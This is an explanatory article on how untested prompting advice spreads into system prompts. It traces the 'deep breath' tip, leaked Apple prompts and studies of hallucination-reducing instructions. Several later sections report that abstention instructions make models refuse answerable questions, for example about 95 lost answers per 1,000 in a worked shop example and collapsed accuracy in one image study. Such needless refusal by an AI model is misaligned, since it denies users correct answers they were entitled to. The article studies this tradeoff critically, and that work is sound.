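# How Untested Prompting Advice Becomes Deployment Practice

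## What it means to say that a prompt instruction works

A prompting tip is advice on how to word a request to an AI system, which people pass on because someone reports that it worked. Examples are "ask for sources" and "tell it to admit when it doesn't know". Many tips aim at accuracy, and organisations copy them into their products' standing instructions to guard against false answers. An experiment can settle whether such an instruction does what its author believes, but organisations often add it without running one.

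Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant on its website. A customer asks how long the guarantee on a kettle lasts, and the assistant answers "three years" when the true term is two. An employee adds the line "State only facts you are sure of" to the assistant's instructions, asks the same question and gets "two years", so the line goes into the product and stays there.

In July 2025, when people asked Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for its surname, it searched the web because it had none. The searches turned up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added instructions not to use web sources for questions about the model's identity, and later added the words "even when asked" to one of them. In its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, xAI promised monitoring and further adjustments but didn't report how often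 the fault occurred before or after the change.

### The basic terms

The shop's assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one small piece (a token) at a time. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer, which here means the customer's question and the text the shop puts before it. The shop's text, which is the same for every customer, is called the system prompt. It contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. Commercial system prompts include some fixes for quite specific problems. The system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had an order at the top never to "generate or guess URLs" unless confident that they would help with programming. *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), by the software firm nilenso, interprets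 this as a fix for invented links, though that is an outsider's conjecture.

The answer "three years" was a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a narrower definition, "plausible but false statements". The wider one is more useful here because a statement can be wrong about the world or unfaithful to the text the model was given. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts this distinction from earlier work. Suppose the manufacturer has extended the kettle's guarantee to three years, but the shop's page still lists two years. An assistant that is supposed to answer from the page and replies "three years" is right about the kettle but unfaithful to its source. An instruction might reduce one kind of error without affecting the other.

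The shop could also use retrieval, fetching its guarantee page and placing it in the prompt so that the model can answer from it. Or the assistant could reply that it cannot find the guarantee term. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence is called abstention. Either can serve as a mitigation, a measure that aims to make a known failure rarer or less harmful. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) counts retrieval among the effective mitigations but adds that the problem persists in the best models.

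To find out whether a mitigation does anything, the shop needs an evaluation, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as two hundred customer questions with the right answers on file. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any systematic assessment of a system, including its potential impacts.) In a paired comparison, the shop runs the same questions with and without the new line and compares the results question by question. An ablation removes one part of a system and keeps the rest as constant as possible, to measure what that part does. In the same month as the surname repair, after its @grok account on X had posted offensive replies, xAI ran "multiple ablations" to find the responsible lines in its instructions, according to a company statement that Willison reproduces. It named three, including one that told the model to reply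 "just like a human". A company that adds lines without publishing a test may therefore still test them when it has to explain a scandal.

### Why one good answer says little

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and, in normal use, draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the text should in principle be the same every time.

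Even at temperature zero, a model can produce different text from the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model a thousand times at this setting produced 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The variation came from the server, which processes requests from many users in batches. Batch size changes with the load and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

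When a prompt is repeated, the wording of a model's answer varies much more than its correctness. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a rerun of four models on 902 school mathematics problems, in 6,596 different wordings, with identical settings and no random sampling. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes switched between right and wrong, about evenly in both directions. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs when the prompt was repeated exactly, and in 57% when it was slightly altered. Adding a sentence to a prompt can therefore change the answer regardless of what the sentence means.

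Suppose the model gets the kettle question wrong on 12% of runs, the runs are independent, and the new line has no effect. An employee sees an error, adds the line and tries again. The chance that the next answer is correct is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, so the useless line appears to work 88% of the time. A more careful employee might ask five times and require five correct answers, but the chance of getting them is still 0.88⁵, or about 53%.

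Now compare a line that really does halve the error rate, to 6%. It produces five clean runs with probability 0.94⁵, about 73%. Five clean runs are thus only about 1.4 times as likely with the good line as with the useless one, which is very little to go on. (How many runs would be enough is a question for the section on how an organisation can test a prompt instruction.)

This calculation assumes an error that comes and goes, but some errors persist. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports total scores that varied by no more than 1.6 percentage points over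 five runs, but warns against treating that stability as correctness, because some of the stable answers were wrong. When an error is stable, a right answer immediately after a prompt change is better evidence that the change mattered. But the employee could know that the error was stable only by asking again with the old prompt, which nobody in the shop did.

What is missing is a comparison. Psychologists who study mistaken beliefs about cause and effect write it as a difference between two probabilities:

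Δp = P(outcome, given the cause) − P(outcome, without the cause)

*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a pill after which 80% of patients recover, when 80% of patients who never took it also recover. The difference between the two rates, Δp, is zero and the pill does nothing, yet people who see such records one by one often judge that it helps. For the useless line in the shop's prompt, Δp is 88% − 88%, which is also zero. According to the review, the illusion is stronger when the good outcome is frequent anyway and when the supposed cause is present most of the time. Both conditions hold for an instruction in a finished product, because most answers would have been right regardless and the instruction accompanies every answer, so the shop no longer sees any answers without it.

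People reach for a tip after a failure, which makes it harder to tell whether the tip works. Patients, similarly, tend to see a doctor when their symptoms are worse than usual. Hartman (2009), in *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?*, explains that the next measurement will then probably be closer to the patient's average, treated or not, an effect called regression to the mean. The best-known illustration comes from a 1974 article by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, quoted by Decision Science News. Flight instructors noticed that trainees usually landed better after harsh criticism of a rough landing and worse after praise for a smooth one. The instructors credited the criticism, but an exceptionally bad landing is likely to be followed by a better one with or without it. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes vendors who make the same error today when they enrol people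 in the year after a heart attack and then count the fall in their medical costs as savings.

Selective reporting can also make a useless instruction look effective. If one employee in each of a hundred shops adds the useless line after an error, about 88 of them see a correct answer next and have a tip to share, while the other twelve have nothing to post. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that people without AI training tend to generalise from single observations when they write prompts. Selection affects research too. An article in Communications of the ACM raises the concern that some published AI findings will not last because of "prompt-hacking", a term modelled on p-hacking, which means reworking an analysis until the result looks significant.

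Some reports describe failed instructions in detail. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes the development of a physics-teaching agent meant to probe students' thinking without explaining anything. Banning certain phrases made the banned behaviour more common, and an example that the developers had added for clarity appeared in unrelated answers. Both faults were obvious in the transcripts but not visible to someone reading the prompt.

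A user's report still has some value. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly holds that a practitioner's account can establish that an effect is plausible, but doesn't estimate how common it is.

### Four things "it works" can mean

Someone who reports that an instruction works may mean that the output looks different, that the model obeys the instruction, that it makes fewer errors, or that users are harmed less. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

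A change in the output is the easiest effect to show, but it needs a baseline because answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool that can measure both kinds of variation. One mode sends an identical prompt between three and twenty times and reports how much the answers differ. Another makes small changes to the prompt, such as adding "please", and ranks them by how many words the new answer shares with the original. Adding "please" has a visible effect only if it changes the answer more than repeating the prompt does, and even then the tester doesn't yet know whether the change was an improvement.

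Testers measure obedience by counting. If the instruction asks for a source in every answer, the tester counts the answers that contain one, with and without the instruction, often using a simple program. Models do not always obey. According to nilenso, Claude Code's system prompt once told the model to avoid phrases such as "You're absolutely right", but the effusive agreement continued. Obedience also does not guarantee accuracy, since an assistant told to name a source can write "three years, according to the manufacturer" and be as wrong as before.

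To show that errors fall, someone has to know the right answers, run a paired comparison, and keep wrong answers apart from abstentions. OpenAI gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which show how much a single score can hide:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

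o4-mini is slightly more accurate but gives nearly three times as many false answers. That comparison is between models, but an instruction can shift the same balance within one model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which an instruction to abstain eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but also made both models decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a missing answer matters. The scoring also needs checking, because a program that looks for an exact match will mark a correct answer as wrong when the answer key lacks that wording.

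An instruction that measurably reduces errors on one model may not do so on another. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, noticed that Anthropic had removed every "hot-fix" (a short instruction that covers a fault until it is properly fixed) when it replaced Claude 3.7 with Claude 4. The new model could correctly count the letter R in "strawberry", one of the old trick questions, without a hot-fix. An instruction can also become harmful on a newer model. When Claude Fable 5 came out in 2026, one reviewer found that an existing set of instructions for making slides gave terrible results, and got much better ones by deleting much of it.

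The most important claim about a safeguard is that it reduces harm to users, and this is also the hardest to support. Some errors do more harm than others. An instruction might halve the assistant's wrong answers about the shop's delivery dates, yet the assistant might still tell a customer that a kettle with a damaged cord is safe to use. When the assistant declines to answer, the customer may phone the shop or may find a worse answer elsewhere. The evidence therefore has to compare outcomes, such as injuries, money lost or guarantee claims wrongly abandoned, between a group that the assistant serves with the instruction and a comparable group that it serves without it.

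Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, points to a new line in that prompt that forbids Claude to tell anyone that self-harm helps them. A tester could establish fairly quickly whether the model obeys, but could not tell from transcripts alone whether people in distress fare any better. The same revision dropped a passage that discouraged users from relying too much on Claude. Breunig would like to see the data behind the deletion, and can imagine that the passage ended conversations too abruptly or simply led people to use the product less. Usage figures would look much the same in either case.

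## How prompting tips spread into products and policies

The source of a prompting tip is usually hard to find, but the advice to have a model "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step" can be traced. It first appeared in a table of test results, with a score beside it, so readers can compare the original finding with how people later interpreted it.

### Where the deep breath came from

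Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), used one language model to search for wordings that would raise another model's test score. They gave the searching model up to twenty earlier sentences with their scores, three sample problems, and a request for a new sentence that would score higher. Each round produced up to eight new sentences. A program tested them and added the best to the list for the next round. The search ran for up to 200 rounds. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The team used about 260 of them for the search and 1,319 others for the final scores.

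The model that had to solve the problems was PaLM 2-L, one of Google's models at the time, in a version that had learned to continue text but had no further training in following requests. So the researchers didn't ask it to take a deep breath. They put the sentence at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continued from there. These are some of the openings they tried:

| Opening words of the answer | Problems solved |
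|---|---|
| (none) | 34.0% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Let's do the math!" | 76.3% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

The winning sentence beat "Let's think step by step", already a well-known tip, by 8.4 percentage points, or about 110 problems, but it beat "Break this down." by only about four problems. The published comparison didn't test the same sentence without the words about taking a breath, so it doesn't show whether they made a difference. A prompt's meaning isn't a reliable guide to its score either. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" reads like a blend of "Let's think step by step" and "Let's solve the problem together", but it scored well below both.

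The gain carried over to two other sets of math problems, where PaLM 2-L solved 95.3% and 54.3% with the deep-breath sentence, against 85.7% and 44.9% with "Let's think step by step". But the same search for a second model, text-bison, found different sentences that worked best. The highest-scoring was "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", which reached 68.5% when placed after the question.

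*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reports the same kind of search, called OPRO, on five other models. The search found a sentence that beat "Let's think step by step" on two of them, but its best sentence did worse on the other three. For both the smallest and the largest of three Llama 2 models, its best sentence was "The correlation is present". This scored 29.8% on the smallest model, against 24.3% for "Let's think step by step", and 28.0% against 39.4% on the largest. Nobody would pass it on as general advice. The deep-breath sentence came from the same kind of search, but it sounds like something a sensible teacher would tell a nervous pupil, which probably helped it spread.

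### What the retellings left out

News of the sentence reached general readers quickly. The Decoder's *Even a chatbot has to take a breather from time to time* still named PaLM 2 and mathematics, but said that accuracy fell by almost ten points "without taking a deep breath". In the paper, the 8.4-point difference is between two sentences that differ in most of their words, not between the same sentence with and without that phrase.

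In September 2023, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief (2023) ran the story under the headline "This One Simple Phrase Radically Improves LLM Results". The headline left out the task and the model and had "radically" in place of the numbers, though the text below it still mentioned mathematics problems. The newsletter also gave the phrase as "take a deep breath and think step by step", which was not the original wording. The score for this version is unknown, and in the study a near-paraphrase could score more than twenty points lower. The newsletter described the phrase as something the researchers had said to the model "in addition to the problem", which is how its readers would use it, but the researchers had written it into the answer.

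Ruben Hassid, who writes a newsletter on using AI, was among those who recommended the sentence. Hassid (2026) withdrew the advice in August 2026 in *Prompt Engineering 101*. Hassid "used to tell everyone" to add it "because science said so", but now points out that the paper is from 2023 and concerns PaLM 2-L, and that readers have far more capable models. Few people who spread tips publish an honest correction like this one. It came from going back to the paper, which had named the model alongside the scores since 2023.

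Hassid replaces the old tip with five new rules, each taken from a single recent paper. To support the rule that goals work better than examples, the newsletter cites one Mistral model whose score rose from 74% to 83.8% when researchers deleted the examples from the prompt. The deep-breath tip rested on the same kind of evidence, a gain of about ten points on one model. One of the new sources, a study of role prompts, assigned the same role for every subject, and Hassid asks whether another role would do better. The issue then offers paying subscribers a keyboard shortcut that inserts a template combining all the rules, without the figures or Hassid's question.

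### From a list into a company's rules

A tip can spread well beyond a newsletter. Suppose an employee of the shop with the kettle assistant adds a line telling the model to take a deep breath, gets a better answer to a question about delivery costs, and writes a post about it. The employee knows which model and question were involved but hasn't compared answers with and without the line. Someone who adds the tip to a list of ten will probably repeat the line and the claim that it worked, but leave out the model and the question.

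Advice gains authority when a vendor's guide repeats it. This is partly justified, because the vendor knows its own model and may have tested the advice. But the guide is written for all customers, and unless it includes figures, readers can't tell whether the advice prevents half of all errors or one in a hundred, or on which tasks.

Next, somebody adds the line to a template. People copy templates whole, usually without the reasons for their parts. A template copied from Claude 3.7's system prompt, for instance, would still contain the hot-fixes that Anthropic dropped for Claude 4. Finally, the shop's head office adopts a policy requiring the line in every assistant's prompt. Staff can comply by showing that the line is there, and nobody is responsible for finding out whether it helps, but anyone who wants to delete it has to argue for removing a safeguard.

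That chain is invented, but public code shows how instructions pile up in real products. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 Python projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The projects were established ones, with at least ten contributors and six months of development. When developers changed a particular component of a prompt, 60% of the changes were to instructions or constraints on the model's behaviour. Of those, 51% were additions and 13% were removals, so prompts tend to grow. Sometimes a new line contradicts an old one. One prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and a developer added "Keep it short!" further down.

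Developers seldom record why they changed a prompt. In the study, only 204 of 931 commit messages (the short notes developers attach to each set of changes), or 21.9%, mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were about as vague as "Tweak prompts". Two of the 62 specific messages concerned hallucination. A developer who inherits such a project can see an instruction but often can't find out which failure it was meant to prevent, and so has no obvious way to check whether that failure still occurs.

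The researchers also tried to test whether prompt changes had the effect developers intended. They could run the old and new prompts in only seven of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes. Many of the others had no tests for the part of the program that used the model, or needed data that existed only while the program was running. The output changed as intended in four of the seven projects, stayed the same in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers checked whether the output followed the new instructions, not whether it was accurate. The more telling result is that outsiders couldn't test the other 94 projects, although some of their developers may have run tests privately.

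### What teams check before release

Surveys and interviews give some idea of that private testing. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Agents are systems in which a language model carries out several steps of a task with the help of other software. The main survey figures cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in use or on trial, and many of them skipped questions.

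People write most of these prompts by hand. Of 53 respondents, 34% wrote them without help and 45% with help from a language model. Only 9% used automatic search of the kind that produced the deep-breath sentence. Thirty-one respondents answered the question on evaluation, which allowed multiple answers. Of their systems, 74% used people to check outputs, 52% used a language model, and 42% used fixed rules.

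Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Some of those teams relied instead on A/B testing, which gives some users one version of a product and the rest another. This can test an instruction very well if the versions differ only in that instruction and someone scores the answers for accuracy. The study doesn't show how often teams used it that way.

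Human review also doesn't show whether a line in the prompt helps. In some of these systems, an expert must approve the agent's suggestion before anything happens. This protects the user, but the expert checks one answer at a time and would correct a wrong guarantee term whether or not the prompt contained a line about accuracy. Testing that line would require comparing answers to the same questions with and without it.

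The participants came largely through the researchers' professional networks and events for people who build agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. So Pan and colleagues present the study as evidence of how practitioners work, and warn against treating its percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who evaluate products built on language models, found a similar reliance on judgement. Projects often began with "gut feeling" checks of whether an idea was viable. One participant kept a "gigantic spreadsheet" of results from the same kind of prompt, but the scores still depended on personal opinion. Three participants had a language model grade the answers, for example on whether retrieved documents supported them. No automated evaluation was as reliable as the practitioners wanted.

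### The case for experience

Programmers relied on experience long before they wrote prompts. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (*Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, 2016) asked Microsoft staff about 16 claims, such as whether well-commented code has fewer defects, and received 564 responses. They then asked where people's strongest opinions came from. Respondents included personal experience in their rankings 1,033 times, peers 674 times, and mentors or managers 499 times. Research papers came fifth with 257, behind trade magazines.

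Experience had misled some of the staff surveyed. Staff on one large project tended to reject the claim that teams spread over several locations write code as good as that of teams in one place, while staff on another tended to accept it. Data from both projects showed that location had very little effect on quality, so the first group was mistaken. Experience and research agreed on other points, including the claim with the most support, that code reviews improve software, which decades of research confirm. The survey covers one company and predates prompting, so it can't show how people form beliefs about prompts, but it makes the spread of untested tips less surprising.

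People who write prompts have practical reasons for trusting experience. A new wording takes seconds to try and costs almost nothing, so one person can discard twenty bad ideas in an afternoon. Building an evaluation takes much longer. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data, partly because regulated fields have little public data. Another team's customers each had their own tools and style of dialogue, so no standard test would fit them all. Feedback on an agent that handles insurance approvals may arrive long afterwards, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

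Teams also don't know at the start of a project what users will ask or which failures will matter, so a team that waited for a suitable evaluation before writing any instructions might never start. Several teams in the study began with a small set of questions and good answers, collected what real users asked, and had experts extend the set. Participants in *Results-Actionability Gap* likewise used informal trials to decide what a later, more formal evaluation should measure.

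Experience also includes local knowledge that published tests lack. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) examines "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge the answers by personal criteria. Adapting both the prompts and the criteria to particular users could change which model was preferred. A shop employee who answers the phone knows which guarantee questions end in a dispute, and no public benchmark contains those questions. If the employee reports that a new instruction makes those answers worse, the shop should take the report seriously, even if the instruction does well on average elsewhere.

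Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a position paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, go further and defend prompting as a behavioural science. They compare a language model to an unfamiliar organism that researchers can study by watching how it behaves in different situations. Their strongest argument comes from past discoveries made by prompting, including that a model can pick up a task from a few examples and that it often reasons better when it writes out its steps. Prompting also exposed exaggerated claims. After one group reported remarkable new abilities in an early version of GPT-4, another showed that some of them were more limited than one might hope. For instance, the model could decode a simple cipher but had trouble encoding text in it.

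In response to the common objection that such findings hold only for one model, Holtzman and Tan say that the most important ones have held across families of large models, and that trying a finding on several models is a good way to separate general abilities from the quirks of one. The newsletters passed on the deep-breath sentence without testing it this way. Holtzman and Tan also admit that many people who prompt don't do it rigorously, and they insist that only a model together with its prompt and its method of choosing tokens forms a complete system that can be evaluated. On that view, 80.2% was the score of PaLM 2-L with that opening on that test, not a property of the sentence itself.

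### Skill at adapting, and fixed rules

The best evidence that experience improves prompts comes from two experiments with image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) first asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to a model. Each participant used either DALL-E 2 or a version of its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which, and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. A program scored how closely each result resembled the target, and the best fifth of participants earned a bonus.

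People with DALL-E 3 did better, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much of the gain came from the longer prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts again on DALL-E 3. That allowed them to split the gain into two parts:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

Switching to the better model without changing the prompts accounted for 51% of the gain, and people adapting their prompts accounted for about 48%. The total gain was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 2, they found no significant benefit.

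In the second experiment, 1,857 people used the same set-up but designed a logo instead of matching a picture. DALL-E 3 again did better. This time about 93% of the gain came from the model and 7% from adapted prompts, and the 7% was not statistically significant. The effect of adapting prompts therefore depends heavily on the task.

The "half" figure has also begun to spread. MIT Sloan's own summary, *Study*, covers only the first experiment, under a headline that results "depend on user prompts as much as models", but it includes Jahani's warning that open-ended tasks might turn out differently, as they did in the logo experiment.

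The participants who copied pictures had the target on the screen beside their attempts, so they could see how far off they were and try again. At the shop, a customer who reads a false claim that a kettle has a three-year guarantee sees nothing wrong with it, and neither does an employee who hasn't looked up the guarantee's length. Practice can improve a prompt quickly when people can see the errors, but many hallucinations look correct to the person reading them.

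The experiments also included something close to a fixed rule. A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without the participants' knowledge, usually by adding detail. This made no significant difference in the logo task. In the copying task, it removed 58% of the gain from the better model, apparently because the added details made it harder to match the target. MIT Sloan reports this as a 58% fall in performance, which is a much larger effect. The participants could adapt their own wording but couldn't see or switch off the rewriting, much like users of a product with an untested line in its system prompt.

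## Telling the model not to make things up

In August 2024, a Reddit user searched the files of a test version of macOS 15.1 and found what looked like the system prompts for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. One was for replying to email. It supplied the model with an email, a draft reply and some questions with their answers, along with an instruction to write a natural reply of at most 50 words. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) quotes the prompt's last two sentences: "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

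MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* lists this prompt under Writing Tools and prints two others. One is for Memories, which makes video stories from a user's photos, and it bans political, violent or sad stories. The other is for Smart Reply in Apple Mail, and it guards against invented facts in a quite different way. The model picks out the questions in an email and suggests short answers, and the user chooses among them. If a friend asks which day suits for dinner, the user picks Friday and the model doesn't have to guess. According to the prompt, this step is meant to reduce hallucination.

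A correct reply from Apple Mail is weak evidence that the two sentences work, because the user has already supplied some of the facts most likely to go wrong. Apple doesn't seem to have published a paired comparison of replies with and without them, though it may have run one.

### What each kind of instruction could change

"Do not hallucinate" forbids a result without saying what the model should do differently. One reader of the MacRumors article commented that the model doesn't know whether it is hallucinating, and research partly supports this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to tell right answers from wrong is often missing even from a model's internal states, and points to factual errors that models make with high confidence. The instruction can't prevent an error when nothing inside the model distinguishes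 it from a correct answer. If the model has some internal sign of doubt, the instruction might help, or it might only make the model word the same false claim more cautiously.

A warning that the input may be wrong gives the model something to check. Suppose a customer of the kettle shop asks how to clean the steam filter on a kettle that doesn't have one. An assistant that accepts the question may invent cleaning instructions. If the prompt warns that customers sometimes get details wrong, the assistant has a reason to consider whether the filter exists. The warning can't help with the question about the guarantee, which contains no false assumption, and it might make the assistant doubt customers who are right.

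Telling a model that it may say "I don't know" adds a reply it might otherwise rarely use. OpenAI points out that under the usual right-or-wrong scoring, a guess never does worse than a refusal, so the scoring does little to encourage refusals. The permission can make refusals more common, but the model won't necessarily refuse the questions it would have got wrong.

### One invented detail in a medical case

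The best-known test of a warning is *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), which used 300 fictional patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

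Six models each gave 300 answers under each of three conditions, for a total of 5,400 answers: standard settings, a prompt meant to reduce hallucination, and temperature zero. Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, describes the prompt as a one-line caution that the information provided might be inaccurate. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer passed if it expressed doubt or never mentioned the detail.

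With standard settings, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. The warning reduced this to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which is unsurprising if the most likely continuation of a question about serum neurostatin is an explanation of it.

The warning reduced errors in these cases, but many remained. All 300 cases contained a fabrication, so Omar and colleagues couldn't see whether the warning also makes a model question real tests and signs. A doctor who asks about a rare but genuine condition might get an answer that casts doubt on it. Including cases without an invented detail would have shown how often that happens.

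Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment on a newer model. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs with standard settings and 7.67% with a single mitigation prompt. The first figure is worse than GPT-4o's, so looking only at the standard settings would have ranked GPT-5 lower on this test. Anyone who assumed that the warning removes about a third of errors would have badly underestimated its effect on GPT-5.

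*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a later and much larger trial of a related warning. In research led by Mount Sinai, 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) received instructions to do something potentially harmful to a patient. When short reminders encouraged them to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The study tested whether models obey bad instructions, not whether they invent facts, but the remedy is similar because the reminder directs attention to a possible fault in the request. The researchers also ran each case ten times, and in about a fifth of these groups the model's choice changed between runs, sometimes from safe to harmful.

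### How a third became "nearly half"

The warning cut the error rate from 66% to 44%, a reduction of one third. Yet many people will have read that it cut errors "nearly in half", as Eyal Klang, a senior author of the study, says in Mount Sinai's press release. The release gives no error rates, so readers could not use it to check his claim.

ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025) then repeated the hospital's exaggeration in its own voice, stating that a single reminder can cut these errors nearly in half. Medical Economics quoted the phrase but also printed the two averages, so a careful reader could work out that the claim doesn't match them.

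"Nearly half" doesn't describe GPT-4o either, since its errors fell by 57%. If the published average is a plain mean of the six models, the average error rate of the other five fell from about 69% to 48%, a reduction of 30%. A clinic that used one of those five and expected to halve its errors would, on average, have seen a smaller reduction.

### Fewer errors, more refusals

An instruction can reduce errors without making the model any better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A new line in the prompt makes it refuse half of all questions, regardless of whether it would have answered them correctly. It now gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The shop can report that errors have halved, but one answer in five is still wrong, and 40 customers have lost a correct answer. A line that made the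 assistant refuse only the 20 questions it would have got wrong would remove every error without losing any correct answers. Real instructions fall somewhere between these two cases, and the shop can't tell where from the number of errors alone.

*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) reports that, on legal questions, an instruction to abstain generally raised precision (the share of given answers that were right) but tended to lower recall (the share of all questions that the model answered correctly). The paper describes this tradeoff as worthwhile in law, where a false answer can have severe consequences.

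The 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* also compared its instruction to abstain with a separate program that can block an answer from reaching the user. The program scores three things between 0 and 1: how far three answers to the same question agree, how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average score is below 0.45.

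Ten of the questions could be answered from the supplied text. For the other 40, the model should abstain, because the text lacked the answer or the sources contradicted each other. Each table cell gives the share of hallucinations, then the share of abstentions, so a perfect model would score 0% / 80%.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% / 50% | 0% / 82% | 18% / 62% | 0% / 82% |
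| GPT-4o-mini | 38% / 42% | 0% / 82% | 20% / 60% | 0% / 82% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% / 30% | 6% / 76% | 24% / 56% | 4% / 78% |

The paper concludes that near-zero hallucination required both protections, but in its own results the instruction alone reached zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The block did badly when two sources disagreed, because the models would pick one and consistently repeat its answer in words taken from the text, which scored well on all three measures. Adding the block to the instruction helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, on one question out of 50, and the combination needs 22 calls to the model for each question. The block was more useful in a second test, which had 100 questions and no supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 of them despite the instruction, and the block stopped all 38 answers. But abstaining was always right in that test, so a program that refused every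 question would have had a perfect score.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused 10% of the answerable questions, but that was one question out of ten, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The paper also tested only one wording of the instruction.

The mix of questions matters as well. Four fifths of this test called for a refusal, whereas most customers of the shop ask things that its pages answer. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 questions are answerable and GPT-4o behaves as it did in the test. Without the instruction it would wrongly answer about 19 of the 50 unanswerable questions. With it, those errors disappear, but the assistant refuses 95 customers whose question it could have answered. The same instruction that looks almost free in the table would cost the shop five refusals for each error it prevents. (How to weigh one against the other belongs to the section on testing an instruction.)

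An abstention prompt can do even more harm in models that answer questions about images. *Dr. No* (2026) used one as a baseline for another method. On one set of questions, the prompt substantially raised accuracy on the unanswerable ones, but accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed.

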